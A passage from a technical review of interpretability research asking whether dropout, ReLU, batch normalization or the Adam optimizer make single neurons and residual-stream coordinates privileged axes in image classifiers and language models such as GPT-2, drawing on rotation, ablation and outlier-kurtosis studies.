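| Redundancy between pairs of neurons | Yes | Larger share |
| Performance after removing neurons | Yes | More neurons can go |
| Similarity of incoming weights | Yes | Higher in Zhang and Xu, lower in Mori and Mignacco |

Rotating the activations doesn't change the count of effective features, because a sparse autoencoder can rotate its directions along with them without changing its error or penalty. Rotation does change how similar the units' incoming weights are. For example, rotating two linear units with identical weights by 45 degrees gives one unit with weights 1.41 times as large and another whose weights are all zero.

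Capacity under dropout depends on the neurons, because dropout removes them, but it describes the best code that a layer could use. To find out how much protection a trained layer has, we have to remove its neurons. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) do this in *Polysemantic Dropout*, using language models specialised in medicine. They remove highly active neurons from a layer until the model's answer changes, and use the fraction removed to detect questions outside the model's speciality. This measures redundancy in the neuron basis, but it does not measure the effect of training with dropout, because they remove neurons only when the model answers.

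If a measure depends on the neurons, its value for them still needs to be compared with its value for other axes. Suppose a layer of ten neurons carries a single bit along one direction, as it might in a COPY network. If that direction is random, nearly every neuron's activation depends on the bit, and without noise the bit can be read from any one of those neurons. An arbitrary rotation would therefore produce high redundancy between neurons, and a layer that keeps the bit on one neuron would be unusual. Dropout might have increased redundancy in Proca and colleagues' networks simply by removing irrelevant information.

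A useful control would measure redundancy along randomly rotated axes in the same trained networks. If the neurons gave a clearly different result, they would not be an arbitrary choice of axes. The ReLU could still be the reason, so a second experiment could separate it from dropout by rotating the activations after the ReLU, masking them, and rotating them back before the next layer. The ReLU would still act on the neurons, but the noise would act along different axes. If training then made the code robust to losses along the mask's axes and less robust to the loss of neurons, the noise would be responsible for the original difference.

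## Dropout and single-neuron features in image networks

We have to compare a trained network's neurons with rotated axes in the same network to find out whether the neurons are special. Researchers who did this for image classifiers found the neurons far easier to interpret than random axes. They also trained a classifier without dropout and found that its neurons detected different kinds of things. This second result is much weaker evidence, because it comes from one network and the dropout acted on layers other than the one they examined.

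These classifiers are convolutional networks. Each unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its output is a map of where it responds. Rotating a layer mixes the maps of different units at each position.

### Matching units to concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues measured how well single units match things that people can name. They combined several labelled datasets into one with 1,197 visual concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

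To score a unit, they first find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection. The regions above this level, enlarged to the size of the image, serve as the unit's guess at where its concept is. For each concept, they then calculate

IoU = area in both the guess and the label / area in either of them,

with both areas added up over the images. IoU stands for intersection over union. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, only the best one counts. The score of a layer is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that its units detect. Ten units that all detect dogs therefore add only one to the score.

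The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a concept covers 2 per cent of the image area and the region a unit marks covers 0.5 per cent, all of it on the concept. The IoU is then 0.25. The unit would still pass if only about a fifth of its region lay on the concept, so a detector can also respond to other things. Because each unit gets only one label, the count doesn't show which detectors are polysemantic. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

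Human raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people could describe 194 of 256 units consistently. For those units, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the descriptions written by people.

### Rotating a trained layer

Earlier work found that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. If that were generally true, rotating a layer should change which concepts its axes detect but not how many.

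Bau and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They multiplied the activations of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer by a random orthogonal matrix Q, drawn uniformly from all rotations, and scored the rotated axes in the same way as the units. The rotated axes had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original units. When they tried smaller rotations in the same direction, the number of unique detectors fell steadily as the rotation increased.

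In the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both lost many detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q. To confirm that training can find such a solution, they froze the lower layers of a network, rotated their output and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.7 per cent, close to the 51.9 per cent they reached by retraining without a rotation.

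This is strong evidence that the neurons of these networks are better axes than random ones, but not that they are the best axes. Each axis of a random rotation mixes all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 0.06 on each, so it is very unlikely to lie near any particular feature. If a feature lay along a combination of three or four neurons, neither the neurons nor the random axes would reveal it.

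The rotation also can't show why the neurons are special. These networks used dropout, but they also applied a ReLU to each unit separately, and either could have made the neurons special.

### One network without dropout

To see how training affects the units, Bau and colleagues trained several versions of the scene network and scored the last convolutional layer of each. One version had no dropout. Another kept dropout and added batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and variance over each batch of training images.

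| Training | Networks | Accuracy | Detectors compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with dropout, and three repeats from new starting weights | 4 | About 50.0% | Similar numbers in all four |
| Without dropout | 1 | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| With dropout and batch normalization | 1 | 50.5% | Far fewer |

The network without dropout thus had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. If dropout only aligned features with neurons, we would expect removing it to reduce detectors of every kind.

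The comparison involves five networks, four with dropout and one without. If dropout had no effect, the network without it would still have the fewest object detectors one time in five, and with several kinds of concept to compare, some difference of this sort is likely to appear by chance. The three repeats help because different starting weights led to similar numbers of detectors. A difference much larger than the variation among the four dropout networks would be reasonable evidence of a real change in the network without dropout. But with only one such network, we cannot tell how much networks without dropout vary. The journal version reports the same experiment, so it is not a second test.

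This experiment also did not examine a layer where dropout acted directly. The baseline applies dropout in its fully connected layers, which come after the last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues removed dropout there and then scored the convolutional units. Per-unit noise can favour particular axes in the layer it disturbs, as in the linear networks and the toy model, but dropout could affect these convolutional units only indirectly, by changing which of their outputs were useful to the later layers.

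Dropout may affect the detectors indirectly, by reducing memorisation. Without dropout, the large fully connected layers can more easily fit the training images from details such as textures, so earlier layers are less likely to learn to detect objects. The slightly lower accuracy is consistent with this explanation, though Bau and colleagues did not test it. If this explanation is right, the change in detectors has little to do with preferred axes, and any other method that reduces memorisation should have a similar effect.

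Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, varied dropout in the hidden layer of feed-forward networks trained on artificial data. They looked in that layer for local codes, in which a single neuron can be interpreted on its own. They found more local codes at higher dropout percentages, and suggest that such codes make a network more resilient to noise. This agrees with the toy model at high dropout rates.

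However, dropout also encourages a network to copy neurons. If a network copies each neuron that has a local code, the count of such neurons doubles, but no additional feature has become aligned with a neuron. Counting distinct codes, as Network Dissection counts distinct concepts, would avoid this. The number of local codes also depended on the number of hidden neurons, the sparsity of the inputs and the format of the outputs, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

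### Removing single units

Another way to study single neurons is to remove them and see how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They set randomly chosen units to zero a few at a time, measuring accuracy at each step, until they had removed every unit in the chosen layers.

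The experiments were mainly about memorisation. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels, which had to memorise at least some of the images. The memorising networks lost accuracy much sooner as units were removed. They were also more sensitive to Gaussian noise added to all units at once, so their fragility was not limited to the neuron axes.

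Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to protect a network against the loss of units only up to about the dropout rate used in training. Copying each piece of information to several units can protect against dropout, but training does not encourage more copies than that rate requires. With three copies, for example, removing 30 per cent of units at random destroys all three about 3 per cent of the time, which might be tolerable. Removing 60 per cent destroys all three about 22 per cent of the time.

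To test this, they trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on correct and on fully shuffled labels. Every network kept nearly all its training accuracy until the fraction of removed units reached its dropout rate. Beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, as expected. The networks trained on correct labels were much more robust, and about equally so at all three rates.

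Dropout therefore protected networks against losing units, as it is meant to, but the evidence that it creates extra copies of features is clearest in networks that memorised random labels. On a task as easy as recognising digits, a layer with thousands of units has plenty of redundancy anyway, and raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 did not clearly change that redundancy.

Batch normalization had a different effect from dropout. Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and four without it. The four with it were much more robust to the removal of units, even though batch normalization does not remove units during training.

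They also measured how selective the units were for particular classes. If μ₁ is a unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ₂ its average activity for all other classes, its class selectivity is

(μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂).

Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Batch normalization made units considerably less selective but increased the information they carried about the class. A unit can have low selectivity and still carry a lot of information about the class. For example, if a unit's average activity for ten classes is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, its selectivity is only 0.33, but it distinguishes all ten classes if its activity varies little within each one.

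Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity only between networks with and without batch normalization. Their dropout experiments measured only robustness, so they do not show whether dropout makes units more or less selective.

### Why robustness is not interpretability

A network's ability to survive the loss of neurons doesn't show whether its individual neurons are meaningful. Suppose eight linear neurons carry two features with strengths a and b. In one code, four neurons have activation a and four have b. In the other, four have a + b and four have a − b. A readout can recover both features from either code by averaging the copies, so both codes can survive the loss of some neurons.

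Suppose dropout removes one neuron at random and the readout stays the same. In the first code, the squared error is a²/16 if the neuron carried a and b²/16 if it carried b. In the second code, it is (a + b)²/32 or (a − b)²/32. Both codes have the same average error, (a² + b²)/32, so they are equally robust, even though each neuron has a single meaning in the first code and is polysemantic in the second.

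With batch normalization, robustness to losing units and the number of concept detectors moved in opposite directions. The networks of Morcos and colleagues became more robust, while the scene network of Bau and colleagues lost many of its detectors.

Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization "whitens" the activations and so makes it easier for the layer to rotate during training. Strict whitening also removes correlations between units, which batch normalization does not do. It rescales each unit separately, and so treats the neurons differently from rotated axes. The network with batch normalization therefore had one more reason than the baseline to have a privileged basis, yet fewer of its features lay along that basis.

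A unit can also matter a great deal without affecting a network's overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues found that removing a highly selective unit did no more damage than removing an unselective one. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing more selective units did somewhat less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, reproduced the weak effect on overall accuracy but also looked at each class separately. One unit in a scene network responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last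 convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

The two findings are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues argue. They also show why robustness has to be measured against a particular task. Removing the bed unit does little harm to the scene network's overall accuracy but greatly reduces its accuracy on bedrooms. Even a single class usually depended on more than one unit, since removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

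### Whether the axes matter without dropout

AlexNet used dropout, so the rotation experiment on it does not show whether its neurons would be equally special without dropout. ResNets, a family of much deeper image classifiers, use batch normalization and no dropout in their standard design. In the comparison by Bau and colleagues, a ResNet with 152 layers had more unique detectors than any other architecture, including AlexNet. It also has many more units in its last convolutional layer, so the share that were detectors may not have been larger. Still, the result suggests that a network can develop many interpretable units without dropout.

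Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network can adapt to rotated axes. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 92 per cent accuracy, rotated one layer at random, froze it and retrained all the later layers. They then repeated this for each following layer in turn. The later layers could not make up for the rotations, and accuracy fell substantially, with larger drops deeper into the network. Rotating the trained layers lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with random, untrained ones.

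This differs from the retrained AlexNet, which recovered fully because its rotation came after the nonlinearity, where the next layer's weights could undo it. Brown and colleagues rotated the activations before the nonlinearity, and later weights cannot undo a rotation there.

Their paper does not mention dropout, and the nonlinearity alone explains the result. The experiment shows that the layer's trained weights suit the neuron axes. It doesn't show that a network trained from the start with other axes would do worse, because the rotated layer's weights stayed frozen. It also doesn't show what any neuron represents.

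If the neuron axes are special, separately trained networks might arrive at the same ones. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this by pairing the neurons of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners. When the networks differ in size, a neuron can divide its match among several partners. Suppose two neurons in one network carry two independent features, one each, and two neurons in another network carry the same features in the opposite order. The best pairing gives an average correlation of 1. If we rotate the first network by 45 degrees, this falls to 0.71, although both networks still hold the same information.

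Khosla and Williams compared pairs of 20-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The networks' activations matched best along the original neuron axes, and the match became steadily worse as they rotated one network's activations, in both early and late layers. They found the same when they compared a ResNet with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the ReLU causes this, and do not say whether any of the networks used dropout. If the ResNets followed the standard design, they did not use it.

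Part of the effect could arise simply because ReLU neurons never output negative values, so many of them may become more active together, for instance when an image has high contrast. Suppose any two neurons, within a network or across networks, have a correlation of 0.5 for this reason alone. Every pairing then gives an average correlation of 0.5. A rotation mixes neurons with positive and negative weights, so about half of the resulting axes correlate negatively with the other network, and the average falls to about zero. The neuron axes would then look special even though no neuron in one network has a particular counterpart in the other. A stricter control would use rotations that leave the layer's average activity unchanged.

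Brown and colleagues also compared networks with different starting weights and concluded that these networks do not converge to a single basis. The average match stayed almost constant when they made a ResNet up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. These findings do not contradict those of Khosla and Williams, because the two studies used different standards of comparison. A match can be far from perfect, and even lower than between untrained networks, but still be better than after a rotation.

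*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) cites a newer study by Khosla and colleagues, which found that neuron axes in vision and hearing networks, and in sensory areas of the brain, match across systems more closely than rotated axes do. The paper calls an axis privileged if it recurs in separately trained systems. This is a stricter requirement than being treated differently by the architecture or by training, because the neuron axes of every ReLU network are treated differently, whether or not they recur in another network.

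*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that such shared axes arise from the constraints of the task. The task can't be the only cause, because in a fully rotation-invariant layer, rotated weights solve any task equally well. A difficult task can make one set of axes better than another only if something acts on the neurons separately.

In image networks, the ReLU is enough to make the neuron axes matter. Bird showed this by changing the directions along which the activation function acts, after which the activations clustered around the new directions. Dropout is therefore probably not needed, though it could still strengthen or weaken the tendency of features to lie along the neuron axes.

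### Dropout along other axes

To separate dropout from the ReLU, we can apply dropout along axes other than the neurons. Rahmani and Atia (2017), in *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization*, developed a method for this, although they had a different purpose. They choose a set of perpendicular axes g₁, …, g_N of length 1, write the activation vector h as a sum of its components along them, and drop each component at random:

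h′ = Σᵢ αᵢ (gᵢ·h) gᵢ,

where αᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If the axes are the neurons, this is ordinary dropout before any rescaling. Otherwise no neuron has to switch off. For example, let h = (1, 0) and let the axes lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. Dropping one of the two components leaves (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5), so the active neuron loses half of its activation and the silent one becomes active.

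They trained two ReLU networks on part of the MNIST digits, first for 50 epochs without dropout and then for 200 epochs with it. The dropout rate was 0.2 for the input and 0.5 for later layers. They compared three sets of axes: the neurons, the axes of a Hadamard matrix, and a random set that they replaced after every epoch. Each Hadamard axis gives every neuron a weight of the same size, with varying signs. The table gives the largest improvement in test performance, presumably in percentage points.

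| Axes of the dropout mask | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.03 | 0.16 |
| Hadamard | 2.38 | 0.22 |
| Random, new in each epoch | 2.14 | 0.34 |

Dropout along the other axes worked at least as well as dropout along the neurons, though the differences are small. If the figures are percentage points, the largest gap in the convolutional network is 18 of the 10,000 test images, which different starting weights could easily cause. The safest conclusion is that dropout's benefit for test accuracy does not depend on switching off whole neurons. The benefit also does not seem to require neurons to hold separate features or separate copies of features.

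Rahmani and Atia did not examine what the neurons represented, so we don't know whether the choice of axes changed it. But their design is well suited to finding out, because the conditions differ only in the directions along which the noise acts. The strength of the noise is the same in each, since the part of h that the mask removes has an average squared length of p‖h‖² for every choice of axes.

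The random axes are an especially useful control if they are redrawn at every training step instead of every epoch. The noise then still grows with activity, as in ordinary dropout, but it has no preferred axes because every direction is equally likely to be a mask axis. The experiments of Qian and colleagues did not include such a control.

A direct test would train the same image classifier with each kind of mask, apply the mask to the layer under study, and count unique detectors along the neurons as Bau and colleagues did. The expected ranking of these counts depends on what dropout does to features:

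| Axes of the mask | Dropout pulls features onto its axes | Dropout spreads features across its axes | Dropout does not affect alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Most detectors | Fewest detectors | Same number |
| One fixed set of rotated axes | Fewest | Most | Same number |
| New random axes at every step | In between | In between | Same number |

A further check is to count detectors along the fixed set of rotated axes too. If dropout pulls features onto its axes, these axes should have more detectors than those of an unrelated random rotation of the same layer. This would be the counterpart of Bird's experiment, with the noise moved to new axes instead of the activation function.

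Each condition would need several networks, since the comparison of AlexNets could not show how much networks without dropout differ from one another. Varying the dropout rate would also help, because in the toy model low rates pushed features away from the neurons and high rates pulled features towards them. An experiment at a single rate near the crossover might find no effect even if dropout had a strong effect at other rates.

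## Dropout in language models

In image classifiers, the ReLU can make single neurons special with or without dropout. GPT-2 and similar language models applied dropout to the residual stream, where no such nonlinearity obscures its effect. The stream's coordinates are special, but the main cause seems to be the Adam optimizer, and in the most direct comparison dropout made them less special. Dropout is also a popular explanation for the spare components in GPT-2 that compensate when others are removed, but similar compensation occurs in a model trained without dropout.

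### Where GPT-2 applied dropout

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word) in its text. This vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks to it. In the attention block, several heads copy information from other tokens. The MLP block is a small network with one hidden layer of neurons.

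Every block reads the residual stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. These matrices can compensate for any rotation of the stream, so the architecture gives the stream's coordinates no special meaning, apart from a small effect of the normalisation step before each block.

GPT-2 applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 in three places. One mask acted on the summed embeddings, and another on the output of each attention and MLP layer before it was added to the residual stream. Both removed individual coordinates of vectors where no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. The third mask removed individual attention weights, which determine how much a head copies from each token. GPT-2 did not apply dropout directly to the MLP's hidden neurons, which do have a nonlinearity.

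To see what the masks on the stream favour, suppose a block writes a signal of strength s along a direction u of length 1, and a later block reads along the same direction. The dropout noise in this reading has variance

p/(1 − p) · s² · Σᵢ uᵢ⁴.

If u lies along one coordinate, the sum is 1, and at a dropout rate of 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 33 per cent of the signal. For a random direction in the 768-coordinate stream of GPT-2 small, the sum is about 3/768 and the standard deviation is 2 per cent. But as in the earlier linear examples, spreading the signal only moves noise to other directions. The masks therefore give the stream preferred axes but do not determine whether features should lie along them. In the toy model of superposition, which also applies dropout to a linear layer, features avoided the axes at low dropout rates.

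### The decline of dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes a steady fall in dropout rates over the decade after 2012. Hinton and colleagues began with 0.5. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, from 2018 to 2020, all used 0.1, and the developers of LLaMA (2023) do not report using any.

A developer's failure to mention dropout is weak evidence that it wasn't used, but other developers are explicit. Google reported that it pretrained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, without dropout. The configuration files for Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, set the dropout rate to zero.

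The usual reason for omitting dropout is that large models see most of their training text only once. They have little opportunity to memorise individual examples, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent.

### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. If nothing singled out individual coordinates, their values should all be similar in size. Elhage and colleagues investigated the cause of these large values in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had an absolute value above 6 at least once in a large batch of text.

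Another test uses excess kurtosis, which does not depend on a threshold. If a feature points in a random direction, its coordinates look like independent draws from a Gaussian, up to an overall scale. A sum of such features also has Gaussian-looking coordinates, so the coordinates of a single token's vector should have an excess kurtosis of zero.

The measured kurtosis was far higher. After a fixed random rotation of the same vectors, the excess kurtosis was almost exactly zero. High excess kurtosis indicates a privileged basis, but a value near zero does not rule one out, because coordinates can look Gaussian even in a privileged basis. Unlike the toy model's kurtosis test, which followed each neuron across inputs, this test gives a higher kurtosis when a coordinate is huge for every input, even if it never changes.

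Layer normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that subtracts nothing and uses a single scale, so it works the same way in any rotated basis. The model trained equally well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Numerical precision was another possible cause, because computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, but rounding could still have affected training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. The first used the same rotation for all layers, so they computed along one set of axes and communicated along another. The second used a separate rotation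 for every read and write.

Both models performed about as well as the original, and the excess kurtosis of their streams was almost zero. In the first model, the heavy tails reappeared after the rotation into the axes that the layers used. In the second, only small tails remained. The preference therefore comes from the layers, and it becomes strong only when the layers share axes. This is strong evidence against rounding errors in the stream as the cause. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the preference to Adam, which adjusts each weight separately.

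Their article does not mention dropout. It calls layer normalisation the one notable operation in the forward pass that depends on the axes. Dropout masks would also depend on the axes, so the models were probably trained without dropout. If they did use it, the rotation experiments would not rule out dropout as a cause of the heavy tails, because masks applied in the layers' axes could produce heavy tails there too.

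### The Adam explanation

Ordinary gradient descent, or SGD, changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. If we rotate the axes, the gradient and the update rotate together. Adam instead keeps running averages m of each weight's gradient and v of its square, and changes the weight by

−η · m/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.1, SGD changes the first ten times as much as the second, but Adam changes both by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient falls on the first weight, Adam changes only that weight. The direction in which Adam moves the network therefore depends on the axes.

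Caples and Neuhaus tested the explanation by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. With Adam, excess kurtosis rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients, it stayed near zero. They call this conclusive evidence that Adam is the cause, but changing the optimizer also changed how the model learned. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

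A cleaner experiment keeps Adam but changes its axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does this with an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, calculates Adam's update, and rotates the update back. The paper compares optimizers on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. These models use a single-scale normalisation and a modified softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

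| Optimizer | Kurtosis (3 for a Gaussian) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each weight separately | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, eight times as many steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, eight times as many steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no loss in performance, which is much better evidence than the comparison with SGD. However, kurtosis under OrthoAdam was still 188 in a model with ordinary layer normalisation, and 381 in one with a normalisation that learns a separate scale for each coordinate. Both normalisations depend on the axes, so they could have produced the outliers directly.

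With the ordinary softmax, kurtosis under OrthoAdam was 323. Ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, and heads with nothing useful to copy tend to put their weight on the first token. In longer training runs, OrthoAdam lowered the average kurtosis of the other tokens from 142 to 20, but lowered the first token's only from 515 to 446. This is puzzling, because softmax does not act on the coordinates of the stream. Something else must still have singled out coordinates in those models.

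Normalisation probably also amplifies the differences that Adam introduces between coordinates. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest kurtosis with a normalisation that has no learned scales and treats all directions alike. Such a normalisation cannot pick out coordinates on its own. The paper also describes a transformer block without the standard normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. In models with 7 billion parameters trained with a variant of Adam, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard design but stayed below 10 in the new one.

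How Adam creates those differences is less clear. He et al. split each change in kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate and found that the increase came mainly from the higher-order terms, which matter more when steps are large. Smaller learning rates and a larger ε both reduced the outliers.

Other papers also trace the outliers to the training process. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, found that outliers depend on training conditions and are not an inevitable result of model size. *S2D* (2026) describes extreme activations as a preventable side effect of AdamW, the common variant of Adam. Results differ on the separate question of whether Adam needs its preferred axes to work well. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that random rotations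 of the parameter space made Adam worse at training transformers, whereas Kaul and colleagues saw almost no drop in performance.

### Dropout and the size of the outliers

Dropout could have been a second cause of outliers in the models that used it. He et al. provide the most direct evidence, although dropout was not their main subject. They trained three versions of OPT-125m, a small open model design from Meta, with and without dropout.

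The kurtosis used here differs from the usual one. It is calculated from the root-mean-square activity of each coordinate over many inputs, as the average fourth power of these values divided by the square of their average second power. It equals 1 if all coordinates are equally active and the number of coordinates if only one is active.

| Design | Kurtosis with dropout | Without dropout | Perplexity with dropout | Without dropout |
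|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.6 | 46.7 | 16.00 | 15.53 |
| Attention with a gate that lets heads do nothing | 4.5 | 28.8 | 15.63 | 15.08 |
| No standard normalisation | 3.6 | 7.1 | 15.64 | 15.15 |

In all three designs, the outliers became stronger without dropout, the opposite of what we would expect if dropout caused them. This fits the noise calculation for the stream, in which a signal concentrated on one coordinate is subject to large random losses. Training with masks on the stream would therefore tend to reduce a network's dependence on a few very large coordinates.

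The models without dropout also predicted text better. Outliers develop during training, so the difference in kurtosis may arise because these models were further along. He et al. do not report how much kurtosis varies between training runs, but three results in the same direction make dropout an unlikely source of the outliers.

Even where the axes are clearly special, an outlier coordinate doesn't necessarily represent a feature of the input. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports that deleting the largest coordinate from the input to the attention blocks of a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters raised perplexity from 15.7 to 448.7. Replacing the coordinate with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.9. Performance therefore depended on the coordinate being large, but hardly on how it varied from token to token. A nearly constant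 value can act as a bias, but it carries little information about the text.

Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with the outlier coordinates, but they do not present it. If that evidence holds up, a few outliers may carry features as well as a constant. The high kurtosis alone does not show this.

### Axes in independently trained models

If training placed features along particular coordinates, two models might have the same features on their coordinates, perhaps in a different order. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that they do not. It compares nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and several much smaller transformers trained on sequences of brackets.

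McCann ran each pair of models on the same text and found the orthogonal matrix that best maps one model's stream onto the other's. He then tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one model could reconstruct the other's activations. The autoencoder explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance in the Pythia models when he applied this rotation, but usually did worse than predicting the average when he didn't.

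McCann concludes that R is effectively a random rotation, based mainly on two statistics. The distance between R and the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle, were spread around it as a random rotation's would be.

Both statistics are consistent with the two models having the same neurons in a different order. A random reordering of 512 coordinates is also about 32 from the identity, and its eigenvalues are spread almost evenly around the unit circle. The distance from R to the nearest reordering is more informative, because it would be zero if the models differed only in the order of their neurons. It was 29.6, only 7 per cent smaller than the distance to the identity and about what a search through all reorderings would find for a random matrix.

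This is good evidence against a general match between coordinates, but a few outliers could still match. Each perfectly matched coordinate would reduce the distance by only about 0.03, the same size as the variation McCann reports. The fit also provides little evidence about directions in which the activations barely vary, because almost any rotation of those directions fits equally well.

Another result in the preprint is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model and found that, in the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of the output directions closely matched a direction in the other model's autoencoder without any rotation. The average similarity was above 0.9. If the two models' features differed by a random rotation, the best match for a typical direction should have a similarity below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from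 the same random weights and kept some of their original directions. This needs to be checked before the main claim can be accepted.

McCann does not discuss dropout. The standard Pythia configuration turns it off, so the nine models were probably trained with Adam and no dropout. If dropout aligned features with coordinates, models trained with it should be closer to reorderings of one another than these nine are.

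Random differences between models are also compatible with Adam's preference for the axes, since Adam could make a few coordinates very large in each model while most features point in arbitrary directions. McCann did not measure kurtosis, so his results do not show how strong the outliers were in these models.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Dropout could also lead language models to develop spare components. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name. The researchers called these other heads backup heads and suggested that dropout during training might have caused them.

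The masks on attention weights make this plausible. A head that puts all its attention on "Mary" loses that connection in 10 per cent of training steps. If two heads can copy the name, both lose it in only 1 per cent. A head in a later layer could also learn to act only when the name is missing from the residual stream, which would make it a backup rather than one that always copies the name.

The masks on block outputs are a weaker reason. They remove 10 per cent of the output's coordinates, but a head that writes along a direction spread over many coordinates loses little of its signal. Two heads in the same layer also share a mask, because the block adds their outputs before applying it.

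*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) discusses redundant neurons in GPT-2. GPT-2 has no dropout mask on its hidden neurons, so training never drops them one at a time. If two neurons in the same MLP block write along the same direction, the block adds their outputs before applying dropout, so one neuron with twice the output would be subject to exactly the same noise. Copies in different layers would have independent masks, which could average out some of the noise. Dropout is therefore a poor explanation for duplicate neurons within a layer of GPT-2, but it could help to explain duplicates across layers.

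*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) provides the main evidence that dropout is not necessary for a language model to compensate for lost components. McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and other layers compensated for the loss. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely next token. Such a layer can repair damage without being a spare copy, because it reduces the token's score by less when an earlier component no longer raises it.

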